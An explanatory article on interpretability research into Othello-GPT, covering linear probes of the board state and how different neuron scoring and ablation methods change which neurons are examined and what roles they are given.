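# How neurons in small game-playing transformers are sorted into roles, and how the ranking method affects the result

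## Neurons, board games and the Othello model

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of symbols (tokens) and predicts the next one. Most current language models are transformers trained on text. To learn how these networks compute, researchers have also trained small ones on records of board games and puzzles, then tried to work out how individual units, called neurons, contribute to the choice of a move. Some neurons seem to respond to a pattern of discs that makes a square playable, while others seem to track how far the game has progressed. Because a model of this kind has thousands of neurons, researchers usually rank them by some score to decide which to inspect most closely, and the choice of score may affect which roles they find.

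Games suit this work because people know their rules completely. If a researcher proposes that a certain neuron is active whenever the square C5 is a legal move, a short program can replay thousands of games, work out whether C5 was legal at every position, and compare the answers with the neuron's activity. No such program exists for the claim that a neuron in a language model detects irony. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, chose Othello because the network is complex enough to be worth studying and the game's logic provides a standard for checking explanations of its parts. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, calls extrapolating from Othello to language models speculative, since Othello is far simpler than language and has an exact solution.

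### From a list of moves to a neuron

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, built the model that most of this work examines and named it Othello-GPT. Its input is a list of at most 60 moves. Each move is one of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. At every point in the list, the model outputs 60 raw scores, called logits, one per possible next move. The softmax function converts these into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to make the move that actually came next more likely. The input contains no description of the board, no indication that C4 is next to C5, and no label for whose turn it is.

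Inside the model each token becomes a vector of 512 numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps separately at each position in the sequence and to which every layer adds its output. A layer adds to it in two steps. Attention heads first bring in information from earlier positions, and then a block called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position by itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, write the two steps in roughly this form:

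x_mid = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the residual stream into logits. Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the final vector is a sum, and a researcher can examine what any one term contributed to it.

The neurons sit in the MLP. Each has a vector of reading weights r, a vector of writing weights w and a bias b, which is a single number. If x is the residual stream as it enters the MLP (after a step that rescales it to a standard size), the neuron's activation is

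a = GELU(r · x + b)

and the neuron adds a · w to the residual stream. The function GELU multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Large positive inputs therefore pass through almost unchanged, while large negative ones come out close to zero; the output never falls below about −0.17. So r determines which situations make the neuron active, and w determines what the neuron then changes. The output of the whole MLP is the sum of a · w over all its neurons, plus a constant.

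### The rules of Othello

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and whoever has more discs at the end wins. The World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello* define a move as outflanking, which means placing a disc so that a row of the opponent's discs lies between it and another of the player's own discs, then flipping that row to the player's colour. The row can be horizontal, vertical or diagonal, and one move may flip several rows. A player who cannot outflank passes.

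Li and colleagues label rows with letters and columns with numbers. The game begins with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. Here is the middle of the board before and after Black plays C5:

```
     3  4  5  6             3  4  5  6
C    .  .  .  .        C    .  .  B  .
D    .  B  W  .        D    .  B  B  .
E    .  W  B  .        E    .  W  B  .
F    .  .  .  .        F    .  .  .  .
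```

The move is legal because it traps the white disc on D5 between the new disc and the black one on E5. D5 turns black, which leaves White with one disc, on E4, so each of White's moves must trap a black disc between the new disc and E4. The only legal moves are C4, which does this down the column, C6, along the diagonal, and E6, along the row.

In Othello, a disc never leaves the board, but it can change colour many times, and a move can flip discs far from the square played. This makes the state of the board hard to work out from a list of moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) splits the legality of a move into three conditions that a program can check one by one: the square is empty, the disc flanks at least one opposing disc, and the right player is moving.

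### Othello-GPT and what it learned to predict

Othello-GPT has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, and about 25 million parameters. Each layer has 2,048 neurons, for a total of 16,384, and their input and output weights make up about two thirds of the parameters. Li and colleagues trained one version on about 140,000 games between human players and another, the one used in the neuron studies, on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

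In random play, each legal move is equally likely to come next, so the best possible prediction gives each of the K legal moves a probability of 1/K and every other move zero. After the opening move C5, for example, C4, C6 and E6 each get one third. Favoring strong moves over weak ones would not improve the model's predictions, so its neurons have to do with legality, or with something that helps to establish legality, and have little to do with strategy.

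Li and colleagues found that the trained Othello model's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% for the same network before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained again without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, and the error rate was still only 0.02%. This measure is lenient, though, because it counts only the model's top move. Cao and colleagues added up the probability that the model gives to all illegal moves and found that it grows as the game goes on, to 7.1% at move 58.

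Learning to choose legal moves takes a great deal of data. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven existing language-model designs on the same task. A version of GPT-2 with no earlier training on text chose an illegal move 49.2% of the time after training on 2,000 random games and 10.4% after 2 million. With the full set, all seven fell below 0.1%. Li and colleagues' model trained on human games chose an illegal move 5.17% of the time. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others in which this model, unlike the one trained on random games, could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board.

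### Reading the board with probes

A model that predicts legal moves this well might track the board internally, or it might rely only on many correlations between moves. Li and colleagues used probes to test for an internal board. A probe is a small classifier, trained after the model is finished, that predicts a fact from the residual stream. A linear probe for one square computes softmax(W x), where x is the residual stream vector and W has a row of weights for each possible state of the square. Each row is a direction in the residual stream, and the probe picks the state whose direction has the largest dot product with x. With three states for each of 64 squares, there are 192 directions.

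Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty performed poorly. Their error rate never fell below 20%, only a few points better than the 27 to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer, which can represent non-linear relations, reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with around 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

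Nanda doubted the second half of this, since a probe with a hidden layer can do some of the computing itself. He found the explanation through one neuron. Neuron 1393 of layer 5 (L5N1393, with layers and neurons counted from 0) was active on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 black, and on even moves when D1 was black and E2 white. Black normally plays the odd moves, so in both cases the player about to move owned E2 and the opponent owned D1. Linear probes worked once Nanda trained them on the relative states "mine", "yours" and "empty".

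The linear probes failed with the first choice of states, black, white and empty, because a disc's colour does not determine whether it belongs to the player to move. If the residual stream is positive along some direction when a square holds a disc of the player to move, and negative when it holds one of the opponent's, then a black disc that stays in place gives a positive value on Black's turn and a negative value on White's. No single threshold on that value can identify black discs. A linear probe can still tell occupied squares from empty ones. On average, about half the squares are occupied over a game, so a probe that gets the empty squares right and guesses the colour of the rest at random should be correct about three-quarters of the time.

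That is very nearly what the measurements show. Nanda and colleagues tested all three probes on 1,000 games that they had held back from training:

| Probe | States | Accuracy across the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2%, then level at about 75% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4%, rising to 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9%, rising to 99.6% |

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own eight-layer model and got almost the same figures, with about 75% for the absolute colours and a rise from 90.8% to 99.5% for the relative ones. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe score means little until someone compares it with what simple features of the input would predict without the model. Nanda and colleagues give one such comparison for Othello. Always guessing each square's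 most common state at that point in a game is right 61.8% of the time, far below the accuracy of the best linear probe for relative states.

Even a very accurate probe shows only that the information is present, and the model might not use it. To test whether it does, researchers edit the residual stream partway through a computation and check how the logits change. Take the position above, with White to move. If an edit turns D5 from "yours" into "mine", the model should stop predicting C6 as a legal move and start predicting B5, D3 and F5, even though the list of moves it was given has not changed.

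Li and colleagues made such edits by gradient descent, adjusting the activations until the non-linear probe's output matched the altered board. In each test case they took the model's top N moves, where N is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The average over 1,000 cases was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game could reach, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues instead added a scaled copy of the probe's direction for the new state to the residual stream at each layer. Changing a disc's colour this way gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc gave 0.02, compared with 2.73.

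This is strong evidence that the full-size model uses these directions, but model size matters. Hazineh and colleagues found that a single-layer model also encodes the board linearly and picks legal moves about 95% of the time, but editing its encoded board does not steer its choices. In their eight-layer model, edits at the last two layers also had no effect, even though the probes there are close to their most accurate. The 192 directions may also share some structure. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) reached 99% accuracy with a probe that has one vector for each square, one for each state and a rule for combining them. They could recover the separate linear directions from this probe.

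### First the board, then the moves

These results led to a two-stage picture of the model, which researchers have since taken for granted when trying to label neurons. Singh and colleagues place the first stage, computing the board, in layers 0 to 4 and the second, finding the legal moves, in layers 5 and 6. Layer 7 seems to tidy the output.

A model with eight layers does not have enough successive steps to replay sixty moves, so the first stage cannot update the board after every move as a person would. Nanda and colleagues traced parts of what it does instead. The attention heads of the first layer spread information about which squares players have used, and directly after them a probe tells empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy. Some heads attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. The residual stream also has linear directions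 for the discs that flip on the current move. The rest of the computation may rely on many independent rules, each for a small part of the board. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found evidence of such rules in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, though they could not exclude a single compact algorithm alongside them.

The probe directions can be used to label neurons. Comparing a neuron's input weights with them shows which squares and states it responds to. Comparing its output weights with them, or with the logit directions, suggests whether it changes the model's representation of the board or the score of a move. The input weights of neuron L5N1393 match "C0 empty, D1 yours, E2 mine" (Nanda counts columns from 0), a diagonal that makes C0 a legal move. Later studies call this a pattern neuron, and its place in layer 5 fits the second stage.

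The stages do not always follow a strict order. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where the probes had all 64 squares right with the earliest layer where applying the unembedding gave the correct set of legal moves. From about move 30 onwards, the legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common as the game went on. It still happened when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make the moves legal. One possible reason is that most empty squares are legal late in the game, so a simpler test may be enough. The model still uses its board representation at that stage, since editing it after move 30 gave an average error of 0.112, compared with 1.988 without the edit.

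## How neurons are scored, ranked and given a role

Nanda worked out what L5N1393 does by examining that one neuron. Researchers who want an overview of the whole model usually start by scoring every neuron, ranking them by score and keeping the top ones. For each neuron they keep, they look at which inputs make it active and what it adds to the residual stream, then describe its role, for example "detects that C5 is legal". Finally, they test the description by changing the neuron's activation and measuring how the output changes.

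Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, followed this procedure with BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words. They looked for neurons that help it complete facts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each MLP neuron by its contribution to the probability of the right answer. For each wording of a fact, they kept the neurons that scored more than a fifth of the maximum. They then dropped neurons that appeared for too few of the wordings, which left about four per fact. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When they chose neurons by activation alone, setting them to zero reduced the probability by only 1.5%.

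Three invented neurons illustrate why the score matters so much. All three are in the last layer, and we consider only their effect on the logit of one move, C5. If we ignore the rescaling before the unembedding, each neuron adds its activation times a fixed output weight to that logit. Neuron A's activation is 2.0 in every position (every point in every game), and its output weight is 0.5. Neuron B's activation is 3.0 in 10% of positions and 0 in the rest, and its output weight is 0.8. Neuron C's activation is 1.0 in half the positions and 0 in the other half. Its output weight is −1.2, so it lowers the logit whenever it is active.

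### Scores based on when a neuron is active

The simplest score is mean activation, the average of a neuron's activation a over many positions. It measures how active the neuron is overall and ranks A first with 2.0, ahead of C with 0.5 and B with 0.3. Peak activation, the highest value in the sample, measures how strongly a neuron can respond and ranks B first with 3.0.

Neither score has anything to do with a particular feature of the board. To find neurons that respond to one, researchers can use selectivity:

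selectivity = (mean of a where the feature is present) − (mean of a where it is absent)

Suppose C5 is legal in 20% of positions, and B is active in half of those and nowhere else. B's mean activation is 1.5 where C5 is legal and 0 elsewhere, so its selectivity is 1.5. A's selectivity is 0 because its activation never changes. The sign of the selectivity can also matter. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) studies a small transformer that sorts elliptic curves into rank 0 and rank 1, and assigns each neuron a role by this sign alone. Neurons with a higher average activation on rank 0 curves are rank 0 detectors, and those with a lower average are rank 1 detectors.

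A neuron's measured selectivity depends on the positions used for comparison. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) searched language models for neurons that respond to any of over 100 features, and gives the example of a neuron for politicians. If the comparison set consists of random words, a neuron that responds to people in general will score just as well as one specific to politicians. Similarly, a move to C5 in Othello is legal only if the square is empty, so comparing positions where it is legal with all others would also give high scores to neurons that only detect an empty C5. Comparing only with positions where C5 is empty but illegal avoids this.

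A more elaborate option is to train a linear classifier on all the neurons together and rank them by the size of their weights. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) describes a version with a penalty that pushes most of these weights to zero. If two neurons carry the same information, the classifier may use only one of them, and the other then ranks low even though it responds to the feature just as well. Gurnee and colleagues found that the single neuron with the largest difference in means identified a feature about as accurately as the neuron chosen by a search method that took roughly 180 times as long. But they had used the difference in means to narrow down the candidates for every method, so their comparison could not reveal good neurons that the simple score misses.

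### Scores based on a neuron's effect

A very active neuron can still have little effect if its output weights are small or later layers don't use its output. Weight size measures how much effect a neuron could have. For a single move, it is the absolute value of w · u, where w is the neuron's output weight vector and u is the unembedding column for that move. For the neuron's output in general, researchers use the length of w. In the example, C ranks first by weight size, with 1.2.

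This score doesn't depend on how often or how strongly the neuron is active. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) therefore multiplies activation by the length of the output vector. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) found that the size of a neuron's weights can be a poor guide to its importance, even in a simple network that recognizes handwritten digits. When the network had barely enough neurons for the task, the two were almost uncorrelated if it was trained without a penalty on large weights, and highly correlated if it was trained with one.

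Direct logit attribution combines activation and weight for one particular output:

direct logit attribution = a (w · u)

This is the amount the neuron itself adds to the move's logit. When B is active it adds 3.0 × 0.8 = 2.4, and when C is active it adds −1.2. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that logits have no absolute scale, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A neuron that raises every move's logit by 1.0 therefore does not change the prediction. To account for this, researchers can take the difference between the neuron's contributions to two moves.

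Direct logit attribution works best near the end of the network. A neuron in layer 2 that writes "D5 is yours" may add nothing directly to the logit of C6, yet a neuron in layer 5 may need that information to recognise C6 as legal. Gradient times activation includes such indirect effects:

gradient × activation = a · ∂z/∂a

Here z is the logit, or another output such as the log probability of the top move, and ∂z/∂a is how fast z changes as the activation a changes. If z were a straight-line function of a, this product would be exactly the change in z from setting the neuron to zero. Computing the product is much faster than switching neurons off one by one, because one run of the model and one backward pass score all neurons for an input, while switching them off takes a separate run for each.

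The estimate fails where the line bends. Suppose that z rises with a until a reaches 1 and then stays level. At a = 3 the gradient is zero, so the neuron scores zero, although switching it off would lower z by 1. Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient over all values between zero and the actual activation:

integrated gradients = a × (average of ∂z/∂a as the activation goes from 0 to a)

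Here the gradient is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3 and the score is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is correct. Dai and colleagues used this score with the probability of the right answer as the output, and approximated the average gradient with 20 steps.

When only one neuron changes along the path, its integrated gradients score equals the effect of setting that neuron to zero, apart from approximation error. When all the neurons change together, the scores add up to the total change in the output, so each one is a share of a joint effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes integrated gradients in this second way, for features that a second network has extracted from a language model's activations.

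### Switching a neuron off

Ablation replaces a neuron's activation, runs the rest of the model and measures the change in the output. Researchers use it both as a score and as a test of neurons that they have chosen in some other way. As early as 2018, *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) used it to check a whole ranking, on the reasoning that removing the top neurons should do more damage than removing the bottom ones. The two most common versions are

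zero ablation: z(a) − z(0)

mean ablation: z(a) − z(ā)

where ā is the neuron's average activation. Zero ablation measures everything that the neuron contributes, while mean ablation measures only what it contributes by departing from its average. Neuron A shows the difference. Setting it to zero lowers the logit of C5 by 1.0 in every position, but setting it to its mean changes nothing, because it is always at its mean. It works like a constant that the model could have stored in a bias.

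Neuron B's mean activation is 0.3. In the 10% of positions where the neuron is active, mean ablation reduces its activation from 3.0 to 0.3, which lowers the logit by 2.7 × 0.8 = 2.16. In the other 90%, it raises the activation from 0 to 0.3, which raises the logit by 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The average absolute change is 0.1 × 2.16 + 0.9 × 0.24 = 0.432. The signed changes would average to zero for this or any other last-layer neuron here, because deviations from a mean always sum to zero.

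Researchers disagree about which replacement is best. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary because there is no reason to think it is a neutral state for the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as the more aggressive choice. Zeroing a neuron can remove a constant that later layers normally receive through the residual stream, which can disrupt them even if the neuron has nothing to do with the task. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image classifiers, setting units to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean.

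Neither zero nor the mean is always the better replacement, and one reason may be that each can give a neuron a value it never takes. Of the invented neurons, A is never zero, while B normally rests at zero and never takes its mean value of 0.3. A third method, resample ablation, avoids this by copying the neuron's activation from another input. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) argues that the problem remains, because nearly any change to one component produces a combination of activations that the model would never produce itself. It proposes replacing the activation with the constant that least harms the model's performance.

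Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, because each measures importance relative to some reference. Their paper is about model inputs, but the argument applies equally to neurons.

Switching off one neuron at a time can also underestimate a neuron's importance. Ferrando and colleagues note that later components sometimes compensate for a missing one. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in the language model Llama-3.1-8B that together make the model favor words beginning with a vowel after "an". Switching off any one of them had almost no effect, but switching off all six changed the prediction in most cases. Dixit and colleagues address this with Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages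 a unit's effect over many combinations of other units being present or absent, but requires many more runs of the model.

### Five scores for the same three neurons

The scores for A, B and C are as follows. Both ablation rows give the average size of the logit change over all positions.

| Score | A | B | C | Top neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | A |
| Peak activation | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | B |
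| Weight size | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 | C |
| Zero ablation | 1.0 | 0.24 | 0.6 | A |
| Mean ablation | 0 | 0.432 | 0.6 | C |

If a researcher labels only the top neuron, the role they report will depend on the ranking method. They would report a constant unit after ranking by mean activation or zero ablation, a rare detector after ranking by peak activation, and a suppressor after ranking by weight size or mean ablation. Each label would be correct for its neuron, but none would fairly describe how the model computes the logit of C5.

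The table omits direct logit attribution, gradient times activation and integrated gradients because their average sizes in this example are the same as for zero ablation. A last-layer neuron affects the logit linearly, so all four methods give the activation times the output weight. In earlier layers their results can differ.

The ranking depends as much on the choice of positions as on the choice of score. In the positions where B is active, mean ablation has an effect of 2.16 for B, 0.6 for C and 0 for A, so B ranks first. Over all positions, B ranks below C because B is inactive in 90% of them. This matters in Othello, where a particular line of discs may be decisive but appear in few games.

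### Measuring how well a label or a ranking fits

Once a neuron has a label, researchers need to know how well the label matches its activity. If they count the neuron as active above some threshold, they can treat it as a classifier that predicts whether the feature is present. Precision is the share of active positions where the feature really is present, and recall is the share of positions with the feature where the neuron is active. F1 combines the two:

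F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

As a detector of "C5 is legal", B has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that high precision with low recall may point to a neuron for something more specific than the label, and B might respond to only some of the lines that make C5 legal. Low precision with high recall may mean that the neuron responds to something broader or to several unrelated things. Neuron A gets an F1 of 0.33 just by being active all the time, so an F1 means little unless we know how common the feature is. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* reports neurons with an F1 above 0.99 for board patterns, and a neuron that is always active could reach that score only if the pattern was almost always present.

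F1 ignores how active a neuron is once it passes the threshold. R² takes this into account by measuring how well a rule predicts the activation itself:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

A rule that predicts perfectly has an R² of 1, and one that always guesses the mean has an R² of 0. Using only whether C5 is legal, the best prediction of B's activation is 1.5 when C5 is legal and 0 otherwise, which gives an R² of 0.44. R² is undefined for A because A's activation doesn't vary. R² suits the method of Singh and colleagues, who train decision trees to predict a neuron's activation from the state of the board.

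To compare two rankings, researchers often use Spearman correlation. If no neurons are tied, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of neurons and d is the difference between a neuron's places in the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The five scores in the table produce three different orders, and any two of these have a correlation of −0.5.

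Spearman correlation can also show whether a ranking is repeatable. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranked neurons by ablation on two halves of the same data. For single neurons, the correlation between the halves was 0.059, hardly better than chance, and the typical effect was smaller than the rounding error. For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation rose to 0.781. The model tested has 250,880 neurons, about 15 times as many as Othello-GPT, so a single neuron may well matter more in a game model. Even so, a ranking based on small ablation effects needs to be checked for repeatability.

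Spearman correlation gives the thousands of neurons near the bottom of a ranking as much weight as those near the top, even though researchers may never examine the bottom ones. Top-k overlap is the share of neurons that two lists of the top k neurons have in common. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared neurons by the number that appear in either list. Both measures depend on k. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), two versions of a gradient score shared 42 of their top 50 neurons, an overlap of 84% and a Jaccard index of 0.72, but only 356 of their top 1,024. Two random lists of 50 from a layer of 2,048 neurons would share about one neuron by chance.

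### How a ranking can change a classification

The ranking method most obviously affects the result by determining which neurons anyone examines. If researchers use mean ablation, constant units like A will never reach the top of the list. If they rank by direct logit attribution without taking absolute values, suppressors like C will be at the bottom. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) displays the neurons that contributed most to a prediction, whereas earlier tools displayed the most active ones. Two people who examined the same model with these different tools could list different roles even if they agreed about what each neuron does. A role missing from such a list may be absent from the model, or it may belong to neurons that the score ranks low.

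A ranking also needs a cut-off, and moving it changes how many neurons have a given role. B is a detector of "C5 is legal" if the minimum F1 is 0.6, but has no label if the minimum is 0.7. The figure of about four knowledge neurons per fact partly reflects this kind of choice, since Dai and colleagues adjusted one of their cut-offs until the average was between two and five. When the cut-off for selectivity is zero, as in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, almost every neuron becomes a detector of one kind or the other, including those that barely distinguish between the two. A count of neurons by role is hard to interpret without knowing the cut-off and roughly how many neurons lie close to it.

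The choice of score can even change the role assigned to a single neuron. Suppose neuron C is active whenever a white disc is on D5. Someone who found it through its selectivity would probably call it a detector of that disc, while someone who found it through its output weight would call it a suppressor of C5. Both descriptions can be true, but a scheme that allows only one role per neuron must omit one of them. The results for neuron A conflict more directly, because the claim that it supports C5 passes a zero-ablation test but fails a mean-ablation test.

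Intervention is therefore a weaker check on a label than it may seem, especially if the researcher used the same intervention to choose the neuron. A neuron selected for its large ablation effect will show a large effect when ablated again on the same data. Shilov and colleagues avoided this by selecting neurons with a gradient score on 10 million pieces of text and running their ablation tests on another 10 million.

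## Othello: neurons for move patterns and for the stage of the game

Nanda found neuron L5N1393 by studying a single move. He took the first 30 moves of one game and made a second version in which he changed only the last move, from H0 to G0. (He counts columns from 0, so H0 is a corner.) C0 is a legal next move in the original game but not in the altered one. The model's logit for C0 is therefore high in the first run and low in the second, and the neurons responsible for the difference must carry some information about the last move.

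### Tracing one move to one neuron

To find those neurons, Nanda copied activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. He started with whole layers. The MLPs of layers 0, 5 and 6 mattered a lot, and the attention heads of layer 7 and the MLP of layer 4 mattered a little. He then compared each neuron's direct logit attribution to C0 in the two runs. Most neurons made almost no difference, which left about ten to examine. Two neurons in layer 7 had large effects that nearly cancelled out (+2.43 and −2.47).

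Patching all 16,384 neurons one at a time would have taken too long, so Nanda patched only those whose activations differed most between the runs. The result depended on the direction of the patch. When he put a neuron's value from the altered game into the original one, no single neuron was necessary for the high logit, although those in layer 7 mattered slightly. When he put the original value of L5N1393 into the altered game, it restored 75% of the difference in the logit. Ranking neurons by the damage from removing them would therefore place L5N1393 low, while ranking them by how much they can restore would place it near the top.

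Nanda's explanation is redundancy. Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT with dropout, which sets random values inside the network to zero during training. A model trained this way does better if several components can do the same job, because losing one of them then has little effect.

Restoring L5N1393 also raised the logit of C0 by more than the neuron's direct logit attribution. One neuron in layer 7 strongly lowered that logit in both unpatched runs, but lowered it much less after the patch. Part of the 75% therefore came from a change in a later layer, which direct logit attribution does not include.

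### What L5N1393 responds to

Nanda then read the neuron's input weights through the linear probes. For each square he combined the three probe directions into two:

emptiness = empty − ½ (mine + yours)

ownership = mine − yours

He compared the neuron's reading weights with each direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Three squares stood out, and they form a board pattern, a line of discs that makes C0 legal:

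```
     0      1      2
C    empty  .      .
D    .      yours  .
E    .      .      mine
```

The probe directions together account for 64% of the neuron's reading weights, so the neuron also reads something that the board probes don't explain.

The positions in which the neuron was most active showed the same pattern. Nanda ran the model on 50 games, about 3,000 moves, and in all 30 positions with the highest activation, the opponent owned D1 and the player to move owned E2. The pattern also fits the pair of games that he started with. G0 lies on a diagonal with E2, so a disc placed there can flip E2 to the opponent's colour and make C0 illegal. H0 shares no line with E2 or D1, so a disc placed there cannot flip either. If the rule is right, a change in who owns E2 is enough to switch the neuron off.

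Nanda then checked the neuron more widely by plotting its activations separately for positions with and without the pattern, and the result was less clear. Nearly all the high activations came from positions with the pattern, but many positions with the pattern had negative activations. The pattern therefore seems to be necessary for a high activation but not sufficient, and Nanda suspected that the neuron also depends on another condition he had missed. He was also puzzled that the neuron slightly raises the logit of D1, which is never a legal move when the neuron is active. This may do no harm if the rest of the model has already ruled out D1 because it is occupied. He did not ablate the neuron across many games, so the evidence that it affects the choice of move comes from one pair of games.

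### Other neurons, chosen in other ways

Nanda found L5N1393 while searching for the cause of one move. To look more broadly, he selected neurons by simple activity scores, using different scores for different questions. To see which neurons affect the logits directly, he kept those with a mean activation above 0.2, a cut-off he calls arbitrary. Many of them acted mostly on a single move, and a few in layer 7 seemed to deal only with the first move of the game. To look for more neurons like L5N1393, he took the ten in each layer with the largest activations overall and found a few that also made sense only in terms of "mine" and "yours". In layers 3 and 4, he picked the neurons whose activations varied most.

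A method that seems sound can still mislabel neurons, as happened in layer 4. Nanda compared the output weights of that layer's neurons with the probe's "empty" directions, and each neuron appeared to record that one particular square was empty. He realised this made little sense, because emptiness is easy to compute and the model already separates empty squares from occupied ones in its first layer.

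When Nanda compared the same output weights with the unembedding, the match was even closer, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9, so the neurons were raising the logits of moves. He had trained his probe on the residual stream after layer 6, where a square with a high logit is almost certainly empty, so the probe had partly learned the logit directions. He adds that the model itself may use similar directions for empty squares and move logits, in which case each description would be partly true. The neurons' inputs fit the move-logit description, since many layer-4 neurons were active when a certain square was empty and some of its neighbours were occupied, as a legal move there requires.

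### A page for every neuron

*OthelloScope*, a website modelled on Neuroscope, extended this kind of inspection to all the MLP neurons. Neuroscope shows the texts that most activate each neuron of a language model. According to *Understand the interpretation of Othello*, each neuron's page on OthelloScope shows how the neuron affects the logits of the 60 moves, how active it is at each point in a game, and how well it separates, for example, a player's own discs from the opponent's. The site orders neurons by the variance of their activation, from highest to lowest.

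Variance is a sensible way to push constant neurons down the list. Of the three invented neurons in the previous section, A has a variance of 0, B of 0.81 and C of 0.25. This gives the order B, C, A, which none of the five scores compared there produced. But variance takes no account of output weights, and it favours neurons that are active about half the time. If a neuron's activation is h in a share p of positions and 0 elsewhere, then

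variance = h² p (1 − p)

A neuron with activation h throughout the second half of every game and zero otherwise has a variance of 0.25h². A neuron with activation h only for a line of discs found in 2% of positions has a variance of 0.0196h², about 13 times less, even if the model uses it to determine whether a move is legal. Someone who browsed the site from the top would tend to see broad signals before rare patterns.

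*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* also used the pages to check a proposed rule for neuron L1N421, which changes the model's record of the board, against the neuron's activity in 50 games. This worked because the rule refers to moves, which are visible in the input. According to the note, neurons in later layers may depend on features that the model has computed, and a display of moves would not show those.

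### Neurons as classifiers of board patterns

Lin and colleagues turned Nanda's observation about one neuron into a systematic search in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from July 2024. They counted a neuron as active when its activation passed a threshold, then checked across 60,000 positions whether its activity matched the presence of at least one board pattern from a group. For instance, a neuron for C5 might be active when either of two lines of discs makes C5 a legal move. To fit its label, a neuron has to be active nearly every time one of the patterns in its group is present (high recall for each pattern) and almost never when none of them is (high precision for the group).

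Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99, or 3.7% of the model's neurons. At that score, for every 1,000 positions in which a neuron is correctly active, false alarms and misses together can total at most about 20. A neuron seems unlikely to meet this standard by chance over so many positions, even though the group of patterns is chosen to suit the neuron and a move with 16 patterns allows over 65,000 possible groups. They found few pattern neurons in layers 0 to 2, as one would expect if the model computes the board state before the legal moves.

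The researchers accepted a neuron only if all its patterns made the same move legal. Without this rule, they would have labelled neurons that are active at every move of every game. At least one pattern is on the board whenever a player can move, so a neuron that is always active would detect "some pattern" with an F1 of 1 but carry no information about which moves are legal.

Lin and colleagues measured how much of the game these neurons cover by comparing them with a full list of 1,036 patterns. Single-move neurons in layers 4, 5 and 6 with an F1 above 0.99 covered 75.2% of the list. Including all neurons with an F1 above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%. This both lowered the cut-off and removed the single-move restriction, and there is no figure for either change alone. The rise could come from neurons that just missed the stricter cut-off, from neurons that respond to patterns for several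 moves, or from both. The higher figure would also mean little if it included neurons that are always active, and Lin and colleagues don't say whether they excluded those.

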